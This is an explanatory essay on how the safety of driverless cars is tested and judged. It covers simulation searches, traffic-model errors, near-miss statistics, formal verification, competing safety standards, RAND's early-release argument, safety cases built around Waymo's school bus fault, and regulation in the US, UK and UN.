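- Diffusion-based failure sampling, which learns to generate many different harmful errors, caused nine crashes. The errors were far more plausible. The truck could not have braked in time in four of the nine, and the researchers blamed its planner for the other five.

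The researchers designed the searches to find crashes and didn't convert the results back to ordinary conditions, so neither 95% nor 3% is a crash rate. Engineers can use such a search to learn what to repair. To estimate how often the truck would crash, they would also need to know how likely each error is in a real sensor.

A simulated opponent with no restraints can always cause a crash, for instance by ramming the car from the side, but engineers learn nothing from that. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore rewards its opponent for crashes that involve plausible driving, and *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) penalizes traffic for straying too far from normal behaviour.

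### Precise estimates from the wrong traffic model

Every estimate so far depends on *p*, the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in three times per million drives instead of once, the true failure rate in the first example is 3 in 100 million. The simulation would still give 1 in 100 million, and running it for longer would reduce the random error in that estimate without correcting it.

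Small errors in how simulated people drive can make safety tests misleading. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a roundabout where simulated drivers keep slightly more distance from each other than real ones do. The simulator then produces too few close encounters, so any car tested in it looks safer than it is.

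Their own simulator does much better. For a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, it produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality, and a similar mix of crash types and severities. They had adjusted how often simulated drivers could do something dangerous until the crash statistics fitted, so this match is less impressive than it sounds. Near misses also matched closely, which is better evidence if they weren't used in the fitting.

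The Mcity simulator has the same limitation. It produced 2.93 crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. But *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simulated drivers crash because they sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and that the team tuned how often this happens to reproduce real crash types. A stronger test would be to predict the crashes at a junction whose record had not been used to develop the simulator. Even that would only test how people drive among other people, and Yan and colleagues warn that drivers may behave differently around an automated car.

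Published simulation results for Autoware vary widely. *TeraSim* (2025) put Autoware Universe's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate, twice the 2026 figure. More than half of the drop came from a higher estimate of how often humans crash. The difference from the 2023 result is much larger. If the 21 million drives for the urban track came from the usual formula, the Autoware version tested then crashed about once in 700,000 drives at Mcity, while the newer one crashed every 330 miles. Changes in the software may explain some of this difference, but the simulated traffic also changed, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

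Physical differences between simulation and reality matter, as well as differences in traffic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared matched tests of a modular system and an end-to-end one, run in simulation and with a small model car on indoor tracks. Pure simulation understated how much real runs varied, and some failures appeared in only one setting. Unrealistic sensor data distorted the car's behaviour more than unrealistic steering and braking did. Inserting simulated obstacles into the real car's camera and lidar data gave the closest match to reality.

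That finding is a problem for the Mcity results, because the researchers bypassed perception and gave Autoware the exact position of every object. A recognition failure like Uber's in Tempe could not have occurred in their simulator.

Simulations miss other failures because nobody included their causes. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that describes driving scenes in six layers, and their 2023 tests varied mainly two of them, the road layout and the moving vehicles. Weather and temporary changes to the road, such as the floodwater and roadworks that Waymo's cars failed to handle in 2026, belong to other layers. If a simulator estimated one death per 10 billion miles, but causes it left out added one death per billion miles, the true rate would be 11 times the estimate.

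### What a scenario test covers

Engineers can also test a car on a fixed list of scenarios. Liu and colleagues' list covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and the driving software Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware hit them in 79% of cases.

Developers could mean several things by "coverage" of driving scenarios. The 14 skills cover crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the local county, but each type includes many situations that the tests leave out, so a car that passes would not necessarily avoid 63.3% of crashes.

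Coverage can also mean how thoroughly the tests explore one scenario. Liu and colleagues reduced a cut-in to two numbers, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to work out which combinations occur and how hard a driver has to brake in each, then chose 36 test cases, with more of them in the dangerous region. To draw conclusions about the cases in between, they assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they apply this assumption over a smaller range when the case is more dangerous.

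That assumption is doubtful for a learned driver, and the study's own results include a counterexample. The roundabout fault appeared only when the two cars were in a very specific position relative to each other, so a test that placed them a few feet differently could have missed it. Testing every combination is impractical, because ten values for each of ten variables already make 10 billion cases.

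A third kind of coverage ignores how often situations occur. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car. This method needs no traffic model, but a large dangerous region that cars almost never enter may account for fewer deaths than a tiny one they enter every day.

Passing a short test also proves little about rare failures. In a physical trial at Mcity, a Tesla with supervised driver-assistance software passed all ten test cases, which used a dummy car and a dummy child. A car that fails a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

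### Inferring crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they could reveal a danger sooner. Two measures of near misses are widely used. Time-to-collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 30 feet behind another and closing at 20 feet per second has a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the delay between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

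The simplest way to estimate a car's crash rate is to multiply its near misses by a fixed ratio. If human drivers have one crash per 10,000 near misses, a driverless car with 500 near misses per million miles should crash once every 20 million miles. This assumes that the ratio is the same for software as for people, but it may well differ for a system with faster reactions and different blind spots.

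Extreme value theory needs no borrowed ratio. It uses the spread of the near misses themselves to estimate how often a still closer one would be a crash. For near misses below a low enough threshold, the chance of being closer than the threshold by more than *y* seconds is roughly:

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how spread out the near misses are, and ξ sets how quickly more extreme ones become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). Suppose a fleet has 100 encounters per million miles with a post-encroachment time under one second, and σ is 0.15 seconds. A crash means a time of zero, so *y* is 1 second.

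| Value of ξ | Predicted distance between crashes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 million miles |
| 0 | 7.9 million miles |
| −0.1 | 590 million miles |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish these three cases. An error in ξ usually comes with an opposite error in σ, which narrows the range of predictions, but the highest and lowest would still differ by a factor of about 40. Data on more near misses would narrow the range further.

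They would not help with the method's main assumption, that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events. That assumption is reasonable when a driver sees a hazard and brakes slightly too late. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may have a clean record until it hits one. Autoware passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and in 71% of them it waited several seconds longer than necessary before moving off. Those wide margins would not have led anyone to predict its 79% collision rate away from the crosswalk.

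The choice of measure can also distort a search. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated time-to-collision from the centre of the tested car, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than head-on or rear-end crashes, so their search found a lot of sideswipes. Predicting deaths also requires an assumption about how many of the crashes would kill someone.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification tries to prove that a system follows a rule in every possible case, whereas testing checks only some cases. Verification needs a mathematical description of the system and a precise rule, and it produces either a proof that the system can never break the rule or an example in which it does.

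Suppose part of a neural network calculates max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are values from earlier in the network, and the car brakes whenever the result is above 0.4. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The car therefore brakes for all of the infinitely many combinations of *a* and *b* in those ranges.

Repeating this through many layers makes the limits too wide to be useful. If a later layer subtracts two copies of that result, the answer is always zero, but a method that treats the copies as unrelated can only show that the answer lies between −0.6 and 0.6. More exact methods check each pattern of active and inactive neurons separately, but *n* neurons can have 2ⁿ patterns. O'Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2018 that verification could not handle the leading networks of the time. The methods have improved since then,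 but the networks have also grown.

Most such proofs for image networks also concern tiny changes to one picture. Engineers might prove that no slight change in brightness makes a network miss the cyclist in a particular photograph. That proof would not cover a cyclist in a Halloween costume, and they could not extend it to every cyclist because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain one.

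Proofs about planning involve smaller inputs than proofs about vision, but the rules are harder to specify. The following-distance proof in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety works because "never hit the car in front" is easy to express in terms of speeds and distances, while "drive correctly" is not. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine an out-of-control truck approaching a car from behind at a red light. The car could escape by running the light, but whether it should depends on who is crossing. A rule against running red lights would forbid the escape, and an exception for emergencies would require a definition of an emergency, which would have its own exceptions. "Never crash" fails as a rule because other drivers can make a crash unavoidable. The rule therefore has to define who is at fault in each crash, and people disagree about that.

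O'Kelly and colleagues see verification and simulation as complementary. Simulation can count crashes without anyone having to assign fault, but the count is only as accurate as the traffic model. A proof about one part of the car, such as its braking rule, holds however common dangerous situations are, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

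## Deciding whether a driverless car is safe enough

Even after proofs, simulations and millions of road miles, nobody knows exactly how often a driverless car will kill someone. Companies and regulators still have to decide whether to allow it on the road, and their decision depends on both the evidence and the safety standard they apply.

### Five standards and one difficult case

The simplest standard is that the car should be safer than the average human driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) called this sensible, because waiting for perfect machines means relying longer on human drivers, who are far from perfect.

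Positive risk balance means that using the automated driving system reduces harm overall. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) requires lower injury rates than human drivers at every level of severity, but leaves out collisions that other people cause and the system can't prevent. Total deaths can rise even if deaths per mile fall. If driverless cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile but cheap rides increased driving by 30%, deaths would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

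A stricter standard requires the car to drive as well as a careful, competent person. This comparison excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who make the average driver easier to beat.

Carmakers' safety standards use a vaguer phrase, "absence of unreasonable risk". The standard ISO 26262, quoted in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. This definition sets no numerical limit, so somebody has to choose one.

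Vision Zero, which Sweden adopted in 1997, holds that no road death is acceptable in the long run and that the people who design roads and vehicles share responsibility for preventing deaths. RAND's *The Road to Zero* describes how the United States might reach a year without a traffic death by 2050. Zero deaths is a goal for the whole road system, and if it were the test for releasing a car, no car would pass, including those that people drive.

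These standards can give different results. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a region's roads. A driverless fleet then takes over all the driving, and deaths fall to 500 a year over the same distance. A careful human driver could not have prevented 450 of those deaths but would have prevented the other 50, such as those of workers inside a clearly closed lane.

| Standard | Does the fleet meet it? |
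|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Yes |
| Positive risk balance | Yes, if injuries fall too |
| Careful and competent driver | Not in the 50 crashes, though careful drivers might have had more than 500 deaths in total |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Probably not, if the 50 deaths share a fault that engineers could identify and fix |
| Vision Zero | No, and neither do human drivers |

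Banning this fleet would save the 50, but at least 550 other people would die, so the total number of deaths is the better guide to whether the fleet should replace human drivers. But a company usually has other options. It could keep the cars off roads with closed lanes until it had repaired the fault, which would save most of the 550 and most of the 50. The careful-driver standard is most useful for finding such faults.

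### The argument for early release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case for releasing automated cars before they are nearly perfect in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

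| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety advantage at release | 10% | About 90% |
| Years until 80% of miles are automated | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first scenario, the cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035.

The model doesn't predict any of this. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the user chooses how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, whether older ones can be upgraded, how much more people travel, and how human driving changes. The model then works out the deaths. A simplified version of the calculation for each year is:

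lives saved = deaths without automation × share of miles automated × safety advantage

If deaths without automation stay at 37,000 a year, and adoption and safety increase at constant rates, early release saves about 777,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves 400,000. Both figures are lower than RAND's, which allow for growing travel, but the ratio of lives saved by early release to lives saved by waiting is nearly the same.

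Only about 53,000 of the 777,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Nearly all the benefit of an early start comes later, because many people already use automated cars by the time they are very safe. The argument therefore depends less on the small advantage at release than on whether early release speeds up improvement and adoption.

A practical difficulty is that nobody could tell when a car had become 10% safer. By the formula in Kalra's earlier study with Susan Paddock, demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, or roughly 245 years at Waymo's present pace. Kalra acknowledged that measuring safety before wide use was an unsolved problem. (RAND also disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the study.)

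### Learning without release, and the risk of a backlash

RAND assumed that automated cars learn largely by driving, so they improve faster when more of them are on the road. But they can also learn in simulation or while a person supervises, as Tesla's customers do and Waymo's staff still do on freeways. The simplified calculation shows how much RAND's assumption matters.

| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
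|---|---|
| Release in 2020, improving to 90% safer by 2035 | 777,000 |
| Improve to 90% safer without release, then release in 2035 | 533,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Release in 2020, then a backlash removes the cars from 2025 to 2045 | 211,000 |

In the second and third rows, automation is assumed to take 30 years to reach 80% of miles. In the last row, the cars are assumed to return in 2045, 90% safer, and then take 40 years to reach that share.

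The objection that developers could improve their cars just as quickly without releasing them weakens RAND's argument but doesn't overturn it. Even if they could, waiting until 2035 would still lead to 244,000 more deaths. Waiting would save more lives than early release only if the public adopted the better cars much faster, so that they drove 80% of miles within about 12 years. Some faults also appear only when nobody is at the wheel, such as the surge in requests for remote help during San Francisco's power cut.

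A backlash could do more damage. Kalra herself told RAND that one crash by a relatively safe car could bring the industry to a halt, and that the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". With the numbers in the table, early release is still a better choice than waiting until 2040 unless the chance of a 20-year backlash is more than two in three. If the alternative is release in 2035, the threshold is 43%.

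So far, the backlash after serious failures has been narrower than that. Cruise stopped driverless operation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, but Waymo kept expanding.

### Koopman's objection: who bears the risk

RAND's model counts total deaths, regardless of who dies. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines driverless cars whose riders never die but which triple the risk to pedestrians. In 2022, about 40,000 people died on United States roads, including 7,522 pedestrians. Tripling the pedestrian deaths and removing all the others would leave about 22,600 deaths. That is 44% fewer in total, but 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year.

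In Koopman's harsher example, total deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit on a marked school crossing by a speeding driverless car that has run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that hardly anyone would call those cars safe, so people must care about more than the total. He considers avoiding an increase in net harm necessary but not enough.

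He proposes several minimum requirements, and a good result on one can't make up for failing another. The cars should:

- do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles
- avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver
- not shift substantial risk onto any identifiable group
- have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall
- obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to
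- never drive in a way that could cost a person their licence
- meet the industry's safety standards
- not increase deaths by adding traffic or drawing people away from safer public transport

Koopman would set most of these thresholds near the level of a reasonable human driver. But his rule against trading one requirement for another could lead to more deaths. If a fleet halved deaths but blocked fire engines slightly more often than human drivers do, keeping the whole fleet off the road would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. Restricting the fleet where it fails would be a better way to apply his list.

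Part of Koopman's argument is a prediction about the public. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that people will compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident because society will demand it, not because it is best on utilitarian grounds. His prediction may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the public would be right to reject a fleet that saves lives.

On the streets Waymo serves, its injury crashes with pedestrians are 93% below the human benchmark, so there is no sign that its cars shift risk from passengers to pedestrians. Freeway construction workers are more plausibly at increased risk. Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered their work zones, and its injury comparison can't show the effect on these workers because it excludes freeways.

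### How a safety case combines weak evidence

None of these standards includes a method for showing that a car meets it. The usual method is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition comes from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write. UL 4600 specifies what the argument should cover but doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

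ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target. The acceptance criterion states how much risk is acceptable. The validation target is the measured result that would show the car meets that criterion.

A safety case needs several kinds of evidence because each kind has different gaps. Road driving includes too few deadly situations, while simulation and hazard analysis depend on what engineers think to include.

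Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new software release has a certain dangerous fault, and that each of three kinds of test would miss such a fault 30% of the time. Passing one test lowers the chance of a fault to 3.2%. Passing all three lowers it to 0.3% if the tests miss faults independently. But if none of the three tests can detect 20% of such faults, passing all three lowers the chance only to 2.2%, which is not much better than passing one. More testing therefore helps a lot only when the new tests can find faults that the earlier ones would miss.

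*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether its cars are safe enough. Several concern the car's driving. For example, Waymo compares the car's performance in simulated conflicts with that of a model human driver, predicts its crash rate, measures how often it stops improperly, and tracks how often new kinds of high-injury scenario still appear. Others cover cybersecurity and whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses.

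Waymo's Safety Board weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than by formula because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up all the risks in a single number. The Board can also approve a release with limits on the total mileage, the cities or the speed of the rollout. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are. The industry also has no agreed method to compare them with, as Waymo (2025) acknowledged.

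### One claim: safe behaviour at school buses

To see how such a case works, take the claim that a car behaves safely around stopped school buses. The hazard is that the car moves while children may be crossing. The expected harm depends on a chain of events:

expected injuries = encounters with stopped buses × chance of passing × chance that a child is in the way × chance of hitting that child

A safety case should address each link. Waymo was relying on the last link when it said that its cars could still detect and avoid children while illegally passing a bus.

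Whether a driverless car is safe enough depends on the standard used to judge it. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, called its performance around school buses "superior to human drivers". He said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the school district reduced the number. At that rate, human drivers would commit about 5,000 violations in half a school year, and the district recorded 23 by Waymo's cars in a period of that length. Waymo's cars would then have had a lower violation rate than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that encountered stopped school buses. If human violations have fallen, that share would have to be higher.

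A careful driver would hardly ever pass a stopped school bus, so suppose the criterion is at most one violation per 100,000 encounters. The zero-failure test then sets the validation target at about 300,000 encounters without a violation. Peña said Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 5,000 a week, it would take more than a year to reach the target on the road, and the software would change in the meantime.

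Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from elsewhere. Engineers could replay recorded encounters with the new software, stage tests with a real bus, and check which other features might make a waiting car move. That last check was the most likely to find Waymo's actual fault, in which a feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses overrode the requirement to wait for them.

After release, companies have to monitor their cars for faults that the tests missed. The faulty software reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first known violation was on 22 September. According to the recall report that NHTSA published, engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The monitoring worked, but that decision came 38 days after the first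 known violation.

A gradual rollout would probably not have caught the fault sooner. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If only 5% of the cars had run the new software for the first two weeks, the expected number of citations in that time would have been 0.17.

A safety case can also be wrong in ways that monitoring its own claims won't reveal. If it counted a remote worker's advice as a safeguard, then the worker's wrong answer that sent a car past a bus in Austin in January 2026 would have disproved that part. A safety case may also blame failures on the wrong cause. Waymo said that the behaviour it recalled appeared only with the August 2025 software. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations "since May 2025", which suggests that at least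 one happened before that software and had another cause.

Companies also write their own safety cases and may collect only favourable evidence. Waymo tries to prevent this by having people who don't run the tests write the case and another reviewer check it, but all of them work for Waymo. The cameras on Austin's school buses were a stronger check because the company didn't control them.

### What regulators require

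American federal regulation acts mainly after a car is on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to find and fix defects. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses without hitting anyone, so the order requiring companies to report crashes didn't reveal these violations. NHTSA opened its investigation after reports of the problem emerged. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA inferred from that mileage that earlier incidents were likely.

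Recalls work best for specific faults. Koopman imagines a city whose driverless cars all drive like average 18-year-olds. The cars would crash more than the drivers they replaced, but there might be no particular defect to justify a recall.

California has more direct control because driverless cars need a state permit. Six days after the Route 101 incident, the Department of Motor Vehicles imposed November's freeway ban by changing Waymo's permit, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards.

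The freeway ban left the rest of Waymo's service running, including more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A partial ban like this is close to the best way to handle the fleet that halves deaths, because it restricts the cars where they fail and keeps them where their record is good.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the standards. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. In 2025 the government planned to allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

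The United Nations also writes vehicle rules, which many countries apply when approving new models. Its Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU rule ties its acceptance criteria to the conditions in which the system operates. Without that link, a manufacturer could compare a car that drives only on dry motorways with people who drive everywhere.

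The UN's vehicle-rules forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, have their safety management audited, and monitor their vehicles after release.
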